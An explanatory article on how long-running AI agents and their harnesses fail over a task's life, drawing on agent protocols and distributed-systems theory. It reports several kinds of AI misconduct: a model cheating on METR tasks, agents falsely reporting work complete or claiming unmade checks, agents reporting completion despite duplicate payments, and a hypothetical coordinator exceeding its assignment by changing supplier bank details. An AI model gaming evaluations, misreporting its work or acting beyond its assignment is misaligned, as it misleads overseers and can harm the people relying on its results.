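# How long-running AI agents fail over the life of a task: stalled, ownerless, falsely completed and reopened work

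## The life of a delegated task and six ways it fails

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that runs it, which engineers call the harness. After a person gives the agent a task, the model picks an action, such as querying a database or sending an email, and the harness carries it out and returns the result. This repeats until the model judges the work finished or something stops it. The harness also supplies the tools for these actions, along with memory and permissions, and restarts the agent after a crash. An agent can start other agents, called subagents, and give each a part of the task.

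When a task takes a minute, the person who asked is usually still at the screen and can judge the answer. A long-running agent works for hours, or wakes on a schedule for months, mostly with nobody watching. The process may crash halfway, the employee who ordered the work may change jobs, or an old copy of the agent may still be writing to the same files. A task can go wrong in these ways even if every answer from the model was sensible. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the change as a move from conversational answers to persistent work, in which evaluation shifts from the quality of an answer to whether the system reaches the intended final state.

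### Why tasks outlast a session

This is partly because models can now do longer tasks. Task length is usually measured by the 50% time horizon in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a tracker that the nonprofit evaluator METR updates as it tests new models. The horizon is the length of task, in the time a human expert needs, at which METR predicts that a model will succeed half the time. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours, or about two working days, were unreliable with the tasks it had then. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in the suite take people 16 hours or longer, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR's November 2026 update adds tasks far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*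 (2026).

In June 2026, METR could not settle on a figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated on some tasks. The figure depends heavily on what counts as a finished task. According to Metavert, it is about 11.3 hours if the cheating runs count as failures and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. METR considers neither number robust.

The horizon measures how hard a task is. METR states that it does not measure how long an agent can act alone, and agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The tasks are also self-contained, and software can score them. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam argues from internal OpenAI and Google data that agents manage far shorter tasks in real work.

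But even an easy task can last for weeks if it has to wait. Cloudflare's *Long-running agents*, documentation from a company that hosts agents among other web services, gives typical waits of hours to days for a human approval, seconds to days for a user's reply, and minutes to months for a scheduled wake-up. Cloudflare describes a long-running agent as existing continuously but running intermittently. To avoid paying for an idle machine, the platform shuts an agent down after roughly 70 to 140 seconds without activity and wakes it when it receives, for example, a web request, an email, an alarm or a call from another agent.

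Each time the agent shuts down, data written to the database survives, as do schedules and checkpoints (saved progress from which a stopped run can resume). Variables in memory, running timers, open network requests and the model's train of thought are lost. When the answer the agent was waiting for arrives twenty minutes later, the harness has to rebuild the context from the full conversation, a short summary saved beforehand, or a written plan with the current step marked. No single process runs for the whole task, so continuing it depends on stored records, which can be wrong.

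### From submission to closure

In this fictional but realistic example, a company uses agents to process its supplier invoices. On the first working day of each month, a scheduled job wakes a coordinator agent, which starts two subagents. The matching agent compares each invoice with its purchase order, and the delivery agent checks that the goods arrived. The coordinator uses their results to write a reconciliation report, then closes the month's task. A payment agent then reads the report and pays every invoice listed as reconciled. An accounts manager is responsible for the run.

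The month's task has a task record, the stored entry that shows who holds a task and what state it is in. Developers have begun to agree on what such a record contains, mainly through the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), a common format for delegating tasks from one agent to another. The Agentic AI Foundation's guide to A2A lists an identifier, a context identifier that ties related tasks together, a state, a history, and the artifacts the task produced. The list does not include a responsible owner or the approval under which the work continues.

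The fullest list of states comes from a proposal of October 2026. Gosmar, Coin and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)*, describe a format in which agents of different makes report their condition to a common server. It is version 0.1, and no standards body has endorsed it. They take nine task states unchanged from A2A and add five of their own:

| Stage of the task | States from A2A | States added by ASP |
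|---|---|---|
| Not yet started | submitted | queued |
| In progress | working | retrying |
| Waiting for somebody | input-required, auth-required | awaiting-approval, delegated |
| Ended (terminal) | completed, failed, canceled, rejected | timed-out |
| Cannot be determined | unknown | |

The March invoice run might pass through most of them. The scheduled job submits the task, which sits in the queue until February's late run ends. The coordinator starts work, then delegates the comparison of orders to the matching agent. One invoice has no order number, so the task needs input from the supplier. The login to the warehouse system has expired, so the task needs fresh authorization, and an unusually large invoice needs the accounts manager's approval. The ledger times out once and the coordinator retries. The run ends when it completes, fails with an error or exceeds its maximum duration,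 or when the manager cancels it. A task is "rejected" when the agent declines it as out of scope or against policy.

The important distinction in the table is between terminal states and the rest. A2A Project's *Life of a Task* separates interrupted states, in which a task waits for input or authorization, from terminal states, in which processing is over. In a later version of that page, a task in a terminal state cannot restart, so anyone who wants a correction opens a new task in the same context and refers to the old one. ASP has the same rule, and its server returns an error code if anyone tries to move a finished task to another state. The Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools and data, also forbids any change once a task is completed, failed or cancelled. All three designs have this rule because nobody could rely on a task's result if the task might reopen without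 notice.

Closing a task requires both moving it to a terminal state and ending the authority to work on it. The protocols help much less with the second. A2A and ASP can reject a change to a record, but that does not stop a subagent, revoke its password or return money to an account.

### Record, process, world and authority

Four things should agree at every point in a task's life: the task record, the running process, the state of the world and the authority to act. The running process includes any alarm or message that will wake a dormant agent, since a long-running agent has no live process for most of its life. The state of the world includes the ledger, the bank account and the supplier's inbox. The authority to act includes the assignment, permissions, approvals and rules under which the agent works, and the person who answers for them.

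While the March run is in progress, its record should show an active state, a process should be running or due to wake, the ledger should be partly updated, and the manager's approval should be in force. After completion, the record should show a terminal state, and nothing should be running or due to wake. The ledger should show March as reconciled, and permission to change the March entries should have lapsed.

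No single operation changes all four. Suppose the accounts manager presses "cancel". The record changes at once, but the matching agent, which runs in a different process, continues until it receives an instruction to stop. Entries it has already posted stay in the ledger until somebody reverses them, and its credentials work until somebody revokes them. In a well-built system these steps follow one another within seconds. In every failure defined below, one of these steps did not happen, or one of the four changed and the others did not.

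Gosmar and colleagues build part of this separation into their proposal. An ASP server separately tracks an agent's lifecycle, its health, its governance status and each of its tasks, as well as whose turn it is to speak in a conversation among agents. A change in one does not imply a change in another, so an agent can be in quarantine while it is still running. If an agent fails to send its regular signals, the server marks it unreachable but still displays its last known task state, labelled as stale because it may no longer be true.

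This scheme covers two of the four only thinly. ASP events deliberately carry no outputs, to keep sensitive content off the server, so "completed" depends on somebody's report. For agents that send only ordinary monitoring data, the proposal counts a call that ended without an error as a completed task, even though such a call can leave the ledger empty. For authority, the scheme has a governance status that applies to the agent as a whole. It can show that the matching agent is in quarantine, but not that an agent in good standing had permission to work on March that expired last week.

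### Six disagreements

The table below defines six failures by what one would find on inspecting each of the four.

| Failure | Task record | Running process | State of the world | Authority to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrecoverable active state | Active | Stopped, or running without any step that could end the task | Required result missing | In force, to no purpose |
| Orphaned work | No current owner, or no entry at all | Running, scheduled, or stopped with a partial result left behind | Changing, or half changed | Nobody now answers for it |
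| False completion | Completed | Usually stopped | Required result does not exist | Usually ended; later steps act on the report |
| Work after closure | Terminal | Still running, or running again | Still changing | Ended |
| Scope drift | Active, with the original assignment | Running | Changes that nobody assigned | Covers only the original assignment |
| Governance drift | Active | Running | Possibly just what the assignment asked for | Rests on rules, approvals or owners that are out of date |

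These names are working definitions, not standard terms. Engineers use many other words for the same problems, and a label such as "stuck" may cover two or three rows of the table. The nearest terms in ASP are "stalled" and "unreachable", but both describe an agent, and a task can be unrecoverable even while the agent holding it is working normally.

A task is in an *unrecoverable active state* when its record shows it as active but the system has no way to finish it, fail it or reassign it. In the invoice run, the delivery agent asks a supplier to confirm a shipment, but the supplier has gone out of business. The March task is still waiting for input in May, and April's run is queued behind it. A task that waits three weeks for an approval is healthy if the approval, a refusal or a deadline can still change its state.

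Such a trap is easy to build. Cloudflare gives sample code for an agent that orders a video from an outside service and checks on it periodically. The routine reschedules itself, at intervals that grow to ten minutes, until the service reports "complete" or "failed". It has no limit on the number of attempts. If the service loses the job and never reports either status, the agent will wake every ten minutes indefinitely while the task stays "in progress". This is teaching code, and a developer would presumably add a limit before relying on it. ASP's "timed-out" state could remedy this, but ASP doesn't require the agent to declare a maximum duration or the server to act on one.

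*Orphaned work* is a running process, scheduled job or partial result that has no current owner. Suppose the coordinator crashes after starting its two subagents. The harness starts a new coordinator, which starts two new subagents, while the old pair keeps comparing invoices for a coordinator that no longer exists. The owner can also be a person. If the accounts manager leaves the company, the monthly job still starts on the first working day.

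Delegation on a long-running platform makes this more likely, because it lets the child keep working after the parent has stopped monitoring it. Cloudflare's subagents have their own stored data and schedules, and a parent can start one and go dormant while it works. The platform records which subagent each wake-up belongs to so that it can deliver the call, but an engineer couldn't learn from even a perfect set of these records whether anybody still wants the result.

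*False completion* is a report or record that work is done when the required result does not exist. The coordinator reports 400 invoices as reconciled, although the delivery agent stopped after 340 and returned its partial list without an error. The term applies regardless of intent. A model may misread a tool's output, a harness may treat a clean exit as success, or an agent may claim a check it never made. In each case, the ledger wrongly records the task as complete. Another Cloudflare sample shows the simplest way this happens. The parent waits for a subagent to return its findings, and the next line of code marks the task complete without checking them.

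The damage usually comes one step later. In *false success propagation*, later steps treat a false completion as true. The payment agent follows its instructions exactly and pays all 400 invoices, including some for goods that never arrived. By the time the bank statement looks odd, several records show that March was in order, but all of them derive from the coordinator's one report.

Work after closure takes two forms. *Unauthorized continuation* is work that does not stop when its task is closed. For example, the accounts manager cancels the March run because of a wrong exchange rate and the record changes to "canceled", but the matching agent keeps posting entries at the wrong rate. *Silent reactivation* is work on a closed task that starts again without a recorded, authorized decision to reopen it. Suppose instead that the March run ends properly on the fifth. On the ninth the platform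 restarts, a recovery routine finds a checkpoint from the third, and the matching agent resumes from there and posts two days of entries a second time.

On the ninth, continuation and reactivation would both appear as a closed task with a live process, but they need different investigations. In continuation, a stop order failed to reach a process, whereas in reactivation everything had stopped before an alarm, message or restart started the process again. Cloudflare's documentation describes a small precaution against reactivation. Developers can check the age of an interrupted chat reply and decline to continue one that is more than a few minutes old, so that a stale answer does not surprise the user. A correction to March made in April is neither continuation nor reactivation, provided that somebody opens a new task for it.

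*Scope drift* is growth of the work beyond what was assigned. The coordinator is assigned to reconcile invoices, but it also corrects a supplier's bank details that look out of date, then writes to three suppliers about early-payment discounts. Either step might pass for initiative, because assignments leave a lot unsaid. Nobody told the coordinator to look up exchange rates, for example, but nobody would object that it did. Deciding whether work has drifted therefore requires judging what the assignment implied, whereas checking the ledger can in principle settle whether a completion is false.

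In *governance drift*, the work continues under rules, approvals or owners that are no longer current, even though the assignment has not grown. In January the company lets agents clear invoices of up to 10,000 euros without a human signature, and in June it lowers the limit to 2,000. The coordinator resumes each month from a plan saved in January, and in July it clears an invoice of 8,000. Every step matches its instructions. Cloudflare recommends a saved plan as the most robust way to restore context after a long wait, but such a plan can also preserve an old rule. The plan in Cloudflare's sample contains a goal, steps, a current position and two dates, but does not record the approval behind it.

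Real incidents will often contain several of these failures. Suppose the coordinator crashes in September and leaves the delivery agent running without an owner. Its replacement finds a half-finished list, mistakes it for a complete one and reports the month as reconciled. The payment agent then makes payments based on those figures. Four days after closure, the abandoned delivery agent finishes its checks and overwrites the September figures with correct ones. The crash has now led to orphaned work, a false completion that propagated, and work after closure. The overwrite improved the ledger, but the closed month no longer matches the payments made from it. If each incident can have only one label, two careful investigators could choose different ones.

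## What theory says about stalled and ownerless work

Before anyone can rescue a stalled or ownerless task, someone has to notice that its worker has stopped. Computer scientists studied this problem long before AI agents existed, in distributed systems, where programs on separate machines cooperate by sending messages. Most of their results also apply to agents, because a supervisor waiting for an agent is in the same position as a program waiting for another machine to reply.

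### Slow or dead

Suppose the coordinator in the invoice example asks the delivery agent about a shipment and gets no reply for ten minutes. The delivery agent may have crashed, or it may be healthy and need eleven minutes to reply. The coordinator can't tell these cases apart, so it has to make the same decision in both. It may abandon a healthy agent if it gives up, or wait forever for one that has crashed. A longer deadline doesn't solve this if delays have no upper limit, because a healthy agent's reply could still arrive after the deadline. If a healthy agent's reply were guaranteed to arrive within five minutes, a longer silence would prove a crash.

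Agents come close to the case where delays have no limit. A call to the model may queue behind other customers' requests, a test suite may run for hours, and an approval may take days.

*Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (Chandra and Toueg, 1996) studies systems with no limit on message delay, clock drift or the time a step takes. An earlier proof showed that no deterministic procedure can guarantee agreement among the processes in such a system if even one of them might crash. Chandra and Toueg trace this to the difficulty of telling a crashed process from a very slow one. They therefore let the failure detector, which reports processes it suspects have crashed, make mistakes, and ask which mistakes a system can tolerate.

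In their scheme each process has a failure detector, a module that lists the processes it currently suspects of having crashed. It can list a healthy process by mistake and remove it later, and two detectors can disagree. They describe a detector by two properties:

- *Completeness* is about catching real crashes. In the strong form, every crashed process ends up permanently on the list of every process that never crashes. In the weak form, it ends up on at least one such list.
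- *Accuracy* limits false suspicion. In the strong form, no process comes under suspicion before it crashes. In the weak form, at least one healthy process never does. Both forms also have an "eventual" version, which only has to hold from some moment on.

Either property is easy to achieve alone. A detector that suspects everybody is complete, and one that suspects nobody is accurate.

Processes can reach agreement even with a very unreliable failure detector, provided that a majority of them never crash. In the weakest class of detector that Chandra and Toueg consider, some healthy process eventually suspects each crashed one permanently, and at least one healthy process is eventually free of suspicion. The detector may wrongly suspect all the other healthy processes forever. If it fails to meet even this standard, the processes may never decide, but they will not reach two different decisions.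 For agents, this suggests a design rule that a false suspicion may delay the work but should never corrupt the result. A harness that reissues the March payments whenever it loses contact with the payment agent breaks this rule, because the agent may still be running and the payments could be made twice.

Most real detectors use timeouts. Each process regularly sends a short message, called a heartbeat, to show that it is still running. If a heartbeat is late, the monitor suspects the sender. If the heartbeat then arrives, the monitor withdraws the suspicion and lengthens the timeout for that sender. With unlimited delays, false suspicions could continue forever, but in many practical systems the timeout eventually exceeds the delays. A longer timeout also means that the monitor takes longer to notice a real crash.

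Chandra and Toueg also mention a harsher method from an older system called Isis, which forces a wrongly suspected process to crash so that the suspicion becomes true. A harness does something similar when it kills an unresponsive agent before replacing it. This works only if the kill command reaches the agent, and a supervisor that isn't receiving an agent's messages may not be able to send it commands either.

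In their model, a crashed process never comes back, whereas agent harnesses routinely restart crashed agents. Crashes are also the only failures in the model, so even a perfect detector would never suspect an agent that repeats the same search all night.

### Leases

A timeout can lead a supervisor to suspect that an agent has failed, but it doesn't make reassigning the agent's work safe. A lease makes reassignment safe because both sides agree in advance when the agent's right to work will end. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) defines a lease as a contract that gives its holder specified rights over property for a limited time.

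In a file system that uses leases, a workstation that opens a program file might receive a copy and a ten-second lease on it. During those ten seconds, the workstation can reuse its copy without checking with the server, because the server won't allow changes to the file without the workstation's consent. After that, it has to check again. If an administrator tries to install a new version while leases are active, the server requests approval from every workstation that holds one. If a workstation doesn't respond, the server waits for its lease to expire and then makes the change, without having to determine whether the workstation has failed or is just slow.

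For this to be safe, the holder must stop relying on the lease before the server considers it over. The holder learns of the lease slightly late, and its clock may run slow. Gray and Cheriton therefore give the holder a shorter term than the server:

*t*<sub>c</sub> = max(0, *t*<sub>s</sub> − (*m*<sub>prop</sub> + 2*m*<sub>proc</sub>) − ε)

The holder's term is *t*<sub>c</sub> and the server's is *t*<sub>s</sub>. The message takes *m*<sub>prop</sub> to travel and *m*<sub>proc</sub> to process at each end, and ε allows for clock error. If the server grants a 90-second lease, delivery takes one second and the clock allowance is two seconds, the holder has to stop after 87 seconds. A server that crashes and restarts can lose its record of which leases it granted. It only needs to have saved the longest term it ever granted and to wait that long before allowing changes.

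Short leases free a resource sooner after a crash, but they need more renewals than long ones. Gray and Cheriton estimated this trade-off from a record of file use on their own system, V. A ten-second lease cut the messages needed to keep copies consistent to a tenth of what they were without leases. The server's total traffic was then only 4.5% higher than with leases that never expired, so longer leases would have reduced it only slightly.

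In a task system, the property is the right to work on the task. The matching agent takes a lease on March and renews it with each heartbeat. If the renewals stop, the supervisor waits for the lease to end and gives March to another agent. This would prevent a dead worker from holding a task forever, which is one kind of unrecoverable active state. But in Gray and Cheriton's design, all writes go through the server that grants the leases, so the server can hold them back. A payment goes through a bank, which has no access to the lease. The matching agent might also freeze for two minutes during a tool call, then resume and post an entry before its harness checks whether the lease has expired. To prevent that, the ledger has to refuse writes from a superseded worker. Engineers do this with increasing numbers called fencing tokens.

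### Counting false alarms

Suppose 1,000 agents each send a heartbeat every 30 seconds, each heartbeat renews a 90-second lease, and the network loses 1% of heartbeats at random. A healthy agent loses its lease when three heartbeats in a row are lost, which has a probability of 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. But each agent sends 2,880 heartbeats a day, so together they send 2.88 million. Any of these could be the third lost in a row, so the supervisor will declare about three healthy agents dead every day.

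A longer lease seems to reduce false alarms with little added delay. With a 120-second lease, a false alarm requires four losses in a row, which has a probability of one in 100 million, and occurs about once in five weeks. The supervisor then detects a dead agent 90 to 120 seconds after the crash instead of 60 to 90.

All of this assumes that the losses are independent. In practice they often have a shared cause, such as a failed network switch or an overloaded server. In every row below, the network loses the same 1% of heartbeats on average, and the lease is 90 seconds:

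| Pattern of losses | False alarms a day among 1,000 agents |
|---|---|
| Independent | About 3 |
| Clustered by agent: after one loss, the next heartbeat also fails half the time | About 3,600 |
| Outages of one minute that cut off every agent, about 14 a day | None |
| Outages of two minutes that cut off every agent, about 7 a day | About 7,000, in bursts of 1,000 |

The average loss rate is therefore a poor guide to whether leases survive. In the last two rows, that depends on whether an outage is longer than a lease can last without heartbeats. A one-minute outage removes two heartbeats per agent and does no harm, but a two-minute outage removes four and ends every lease.

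If the supervisor responds to a burst of alarms by starting 1,000 replacements, 2,000 agents will be working on the same ledgers when the network returns. The extra load may also slow healthy agents until they miss heartbeats. A better supervisor would handle a burst differently from a single alarm, by pausing reassignment until it has checked its own connection. If 900 of 1,000 agents stop responding in the same minute, a fault in that connection is more likely than 900 separate crashes. Pausing delays recovery when a data centre really has lost power, but a delay is an acceptable mistake by Chandra and Toueg's standard.

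### Alive without progress

A heartbeat shows that a process can still send messages, but not that its task is any closer to completion. An agent that runs the same failing search 300 times will keep sending heartbeats on schedule, and a supervisor that relies on them will keep renewing the agent's lease.

Marcus is a system that runs many coding agents in parallel. Its *Resilience and Task Recovery System* describes a design in which agents send no separate heartbeats, because any tool call they make through Marcus extends their lease. This is better than a signal from a background process, which could continue after an agent's model has hung, whereas the tool calls would stop. The documentation claims that stuck agents stop extending their leases, but an agent stuck in a loop keeps making tool calls. Marcus flags a task as possibly stuck after five renewals and allows ten at most, but the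 documentation doesn't specify whether extensions from ordinary tool calls count towards these limits. If they don't, a looping agent can keep extending its lease without reaching either limit.

A stricter approach is to renew the lease only for measurable progress. In the March run, the measure could be the number of invoices still to reconcile. A supervisor could require that number to fall every ten minutes, and since it can't fall below zero, the run can't go on forever. The supervisor should take the number from the ledger, because an agent stuck in a loop might still report 30%, then 31%, then 32%. A lot of work has no such measure. An agent looking for the cause of a software fault may rule out nine explanations in three hours and show no measurable progress until it tests the tenth.

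A time budget can stop a stalled agent without a definition of progress. *Closed-Loop Autonomous Software Development via Jira-Integrated Backlog Orchestration* (Calboreanu, 2026) describes a pipeline in which agents fix software faults recorded in the issue tracker Jira. A normal run has 45 minutes and a thorough nightly run has 120. The pipeline also checks for progress at ten minutes, and extends that check to twenty if it finds some. When the budget runs out, the pipeline sends the process a warning, kills it 30 seconds later, discards the half-finished changes and puts the ticket back in the queue. This stops a looping agent even if nobody has recognised the loop, but in a normal run it also stops a healthy agent that needs 50 minutes. If nothing changes before the next run, the same ticket can use up 45 minutes repeatedly, so one long stall becomes a series of shorter ones. The pipeline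 escalates after three failures in a row.

Marcus instead varies the lease with the stage of the work. An agent that has not yet reported progress gets a 60-second lease and a 20-second grace period, so that a failed start is detected quickly. After the first report, the lease is 90 seconds with 30 seconds of grace. Between 25% and 75% of the task, the lease rises to 120 seconds, still with 30 seconds of grace, because there is more work to lose. Past 75%, it falls to 60 seconds with 15 seconds of grace, to catch stalls near the end. These stages depend on the agent's own estimate of its progress.

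When a lease has run out, Marcus also checks the agent's usual pace, and takes the task away only if the agent has been silent for more than one and a half times its median interval between progress reports. An agent that usually reports every three minutes is therefore allowed four and a half minutes of silence. This gives slow agents more time than a fixed timeout might, but it assumes that the next step will take about as long as the earlier ones. An agent that has reported every 25 seconds and then starts a ten-minute test will look dead as soon as its lease and grace period end. If it is still running after Marcus takes the task away, its next progress report creates a new lease. The documentation does not explain what happens if another agent has taken the task by then.

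### Orphans

In a remote procedure call, a program on one machine asks another machine to run a procedure and waits for the result. If the caller crashes while it waits, the other machine keeps running the procedure even though nothing is waiting for the result. This computation, called an orphan, wastes processing time and may keep files locked. If the caller restarts and repeats its request, the orphan's answer may arrive before the new one, and the caller may accept it as the answer to the new request.

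Bruce Nelson examined the remedies in *Remote Procedure Call*, his doctoral thesis of 1981. Textbooks usually list four:

- *Extermination*: the caller writes each call to disk before making it. After a crash it reads the list and orders the other machines to stop. This fails if the network is down, and it becomes difficult if the orphans have made calls of their own.
- *Reincarnation*: after a crash the caller announces a new, higher period number to every machine, and each machine kills the work that it was doing for that caller from earlier periods. Late answers carry the old number, so the caller can discard them.
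- *Gentle reincarnation*: on hearing the announcement, each machine first looks for the owner of the work and kills it only if it can't find one.
- *Expiration*: every call gets a fixed amount of time and must ask for more if it needs it. After a crash, the caller waits for that amount of time before it makes new calls, by which point the orphans have gone.

Expiration is effectively a lease on the work itself, and it's the only listed remedy that needs no message from the crashed caller. In the invoice run, the two old subagents would request more time from the crashed coordinator, get no answer and stop. As with any lease, healthy subagents will also stop if a busy coordinator answers too late.

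All four remedies end a computation without undoing what it has done. A killed subagent may leave 170 entries in the ledger and a supplier waiting for a second email, and somebody then has to take over this partial work. Marcus deals with one favourable case, in which the dead agent saved its work to its own branch of a code repository. The next agent is told to merge that branch and continue, which isn't possible with a ledger or an inbox because they have no such branch.

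### Knowing that everyone has finished

The opposite mistake is to close a task while part of it is still running. Suppose the coordinator asks each agent in turn whether it is idle. The matching agent reports that it is. The delivery agent then finds a discrepancy, sends the matching agent one more invoice, becomes idle and reports that it is idle too. Both reports were true when they were sent, but the matching agent is working again by the time the coordinator closes the task.

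Edsger Dijkstra and Carel Scholten published a solution to this problem, which computer scientists call termination detection, in 1980. It assumes that all the work starts from one process and that an idle process starts working only when it receives a message. Every work message needs an acknowledgement, and the method consists in delaying some of them:

1. When an idle agent receives work, it remembers the sender as its parent and does not acknowledge the message yet.
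2. If more work arrives while it still owes its parent an acknowledgement, it acknowledges the new message at once.
3. Each agent counts the messages it has sent that nobody has acknowledged.
4. When an agent is idle and its count is zero, it acknowledges the message from its parent and leaves the tree. If it receives work later, it joins again under the new sender.
5. When the coordinator is idle and its own count is zero, all the work is over.

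In the example, if the matching agent hasn't yet acknowledged the coordinator's first message, the coordinator's count is still above zero. If it has, it owes the delivery agent an acknowledgement for the extra invoice. The delivery agent can't acknowledge its own message from the coordinator until that acknowledgement arrives, so the count stays above zero in this case too.

The method works only if every agent survives and every message arrives. If the matching agent crashes, its acknowledgement never comes and the coordinator waits forever, which is an unrecoverable active state. Builders must therefore combine the method with leases or another way of detecting crashes. An agent that sleeps between alarms can be idle with nothing outstanding and still wake up later, so a pending alarm should count as an unacknowledged message. The method also establishes only that work has stopped, not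 that it was completed, since a delivery agent that gave up after 340 of 400 invoices still acknowledges its message.

### Ownership in three agent systems

Some recent agent systems reuse these ideas, usually in part. *AgentEvolver* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes software in which agents improve their own tools while they work. Every agent process except the first has a parent. A parent must stop its children and wait for them to finish cleaning up before it can exit, much as an agent in Dijkstra and Scholten's tree waits for its acknowledgements. If the cleanup misses its deadline, the system keeps the remaining processes' identities and errors visible. It also distinguishes an idle process from one that has exited, so a supervisor doesn't mistake a waiting specialist for a finished one.

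This catches a subagent that would otherwise keep running after its coordinator declares the task complete. It helps much less when the whole system crashes, because the saved state can restore a conversation or a message queue but not the tree of running processes. It also can't show whether an interrupted action in an outside service took effect. AgentEvolver solved 82.1% of the tasks in a software benchmark with self-improvement on and 79.1% with it off, but those runs used a single coordinator, so they don't show whether the ownership rules work. The developers have not tested those rules separately.

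In AgentEvolver one system controls all the agents, whereas *MPAC* (Qian, Fang and Li, 2026) proposes a protocol for agents that belong to different people or organisations. An agent must announce what it intends to do, which files or other resources it will touch and when the announcement expires, though less strict sessions only recommend this. If the agent's heartbeats stop, a central coordinator suspends the intent and freezes the operations that depend on it. Another agent can then claim the work, but becomes its owner only once the claim is approved under the session's rules. An agent that leaves the session properly can choose whether its intents expire or pass to someone else.

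Suspension suits the uncertainty that Chandra and Toueg describe, because the coordinator can pause the work without deciding that its owner is dead. In one demonstration, a surviving agent successfully claimed a crashed agent's work. This shows that the mechanism can work, but not how often it does or how it handles an owner that was only slow. MPAC also relies on somebody to claim the work. If nobody does, the intent stays suspended until it lapses, and the result is still missing. A looping agent that sends heartbeats keeps its intent active until the intent lapses. If the central coordinator fails, every agent has to stop changing shared files until the coordinator recovers.

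Calboreanu's pipeline keeps its ownership records in Jira, where people can see them. Before an agent reads any code, it has to move the ticket from "To Do" to "In Progress". If that fails, another agent has the ticket, so the first agent picks a different one. A pipeline run that crashes enters a "Stalled" state, which preserves the evidence and lets the next scheduled run or a person try again.

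The stalled state covers only crashes that the software detects. If an agent dies without changing its ticket, the ticket stays "In Progress" and blocks everyone else. A monitor checks for such tickets every two hours, warns the operator once they are four hours old and raises a critical alert at ten. The first warning can therefore take nearly six hours, and a person must then return the ticket to the queue. The time budgets would justify a shorter threshold. If no run may last longer than two hours, a ticket that has been in progress for three probably no longer has an agent working on it.

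Calboreanu, who built the system, reports that all 152 runs in an initial evaluation reached a terminal state, with a 95% confidence interval from 97.6% to 100%. The interval treats the runs as independent although they share a server and an issue tracker, a weakness it shares with the calculation of three false alarms a day. It also covers only whether runs end, and a run can end normally while a ticket stays stuck. Calboreanu has not yet tested the ticket lock with several agents competing for the same ticket.

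None of the three designs checks that the person responsible for the work is still there. If the accounts manager leaves the company, the first process in AgentEvolver has no parent to stop it, the manager's agent keeps sending heartbeats to the MPAC coordinator, and the Jira alerts may go to somebody who no longer reads them. Expiration would work here too. The monthly invoice job could hold a quarterly lease that only a named employee can renew. If the manager left the day after renewing it, the job would run up to three more times without an owner, and then the suppliers would go unpaid until somebody took over.

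## What theory says about finished work that starts again

When the coordinator closes the March run, it changes one entry in a database. Parts of the work may remain in a message queue, a scheduler, a backup or the agent's own notes, and any of these can restart the run.

| Route | Example | What the task record shows |
|---|---|---|
| A message arrives twice | On the ninth, the queue delivers a second copy of the order to pay an invoice | Completed on the fifth. If the harness opens a task for every message, there is also a second task that looks normal |
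| A retry was in the queue before closure | A payment that timed out goes out again after the run has closed | Completed, usually with no mention of the retry |
| A worker wakes after its lease expired | The first payment agent resumes after its replacement has finished | Completed, with the replacement as the last holder |
| Somebody or something restores a checkpoint | Recovery restarts the matching agent from its state on the third | Completed, if the record sits outside the checkpoint. If it sits inside, it shows "working" again and the closure has vanished |
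| Nobody deleted a schedule | A nightly check for March deliveries still runs in June | Completed, or a new task every night that nobody asked for |
| The agent reads a stored memory as an open instruction | The agent finds its note "chase supplier about missing delivery" and writes again | Completed, with no link to the note |

In most of these cases the record is correct and the work resumes anyway, because nothing checked the record first.

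Agents can misread their own notes, which ordinary software rarely does. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) survey agents whose behaviour depends on state from before the current task, whether or not they run continuously. That state includes memories, task lists, permissions, credentials and triggers, any of which can authorize a later action. One of their questions about each stored item is whether it is evidence, a preference, a policy, a skill or a commitment to act. The note about the supplier could be evidence of an email the agent sent on the fourth, or a commitment it still has to meet. If a summary has dropped the date, the agent can't tell which. If the note linked to the March task, the harness could look up the task's state whenever the agent retrieved the note. Ding and colleagues coded 435 works and found more attention to accumulating and retrieving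 state than to governing it or giving it up.

### Messages that arrive twice

If the payment agent asks the bank to pay an invoice and gets no answer, it can't tell whether the request or the reply was lost. Sending the request again may pay the invoice twice, but not sending it may leave the invoice unpaid. Engineers call a system that resends until it receives an acknowledgement *at-least-once* delivery, and one that never resends *at-most-once*. Many message queues use at-least-once delivery because a receiver can discard a duplicate but can't recover a message that never arrived.

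Duplicates do no harm if the operation is idempotent, meaning it has the same effect whether it runs once or several times. Setting an invoice's status to "paid" is idempotent, whereas transferring 500 euros is not. A service can make a transfer safe to repeat by accepting an idempotency key, an identifier that the sender attaches to the request. The service stores the key with the result, and if the same key arrives again, it returns the stored result without making another transfer.

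It might seem enough for the agent to check the account before resending. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proves that it isn't. Suppose the request times out, and compare two cases:

1. The request is lost and will never execute. An agent that always finishes its job must eventually send it again, say within a time *T*.
2. The request is only slow. It will execute after a delay δ, and the account statement shows payments with a lag λ.

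If δ is longer than *T* + λ, the agent sees the same things in both cases until it resends. It therefore resends in the second case too, and both the slow request and the repeat execute. Checking works only if the delay has a known upper limit Δ, so that the agent can wait for Δ + λ before it checks. With a key, the agent doesn't have to wait, because the slow original and the repeat carry the same key and the service executes only one of them.

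Li tested this with nine models on six simulated services that recorded every effect, so each duplicate was visible. When a payment or other write had gone through and only the reply was lost, the six strongest models repeated it in 0.5% of runs, because they checked first. When the original request was still on its way, they repeated it in 56% of runs. When the network itself delivered a request twice, duplicates occurred in 74% of runs, because the agent saw an ordinary success and had no reason to check.

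When the delay was a fixed 90 seconds, software that waited two minutes before checking brought the share of runs without a missing or duplicate effect to 99%. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even a one-hour wait reached only 84%. In a separate comparison, Li let every service accept keys. Agents attached them in 98% of runs without further prompting, and duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. The proof doesn't depend on these rates, which may not carry over to a real bank because the services were simulated and the tasks fairly short.

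Agents were also poor witnesses to their own duplicates. In 90% of the runs that contained one, the agent reported the task as completed.

### What a key has to identify

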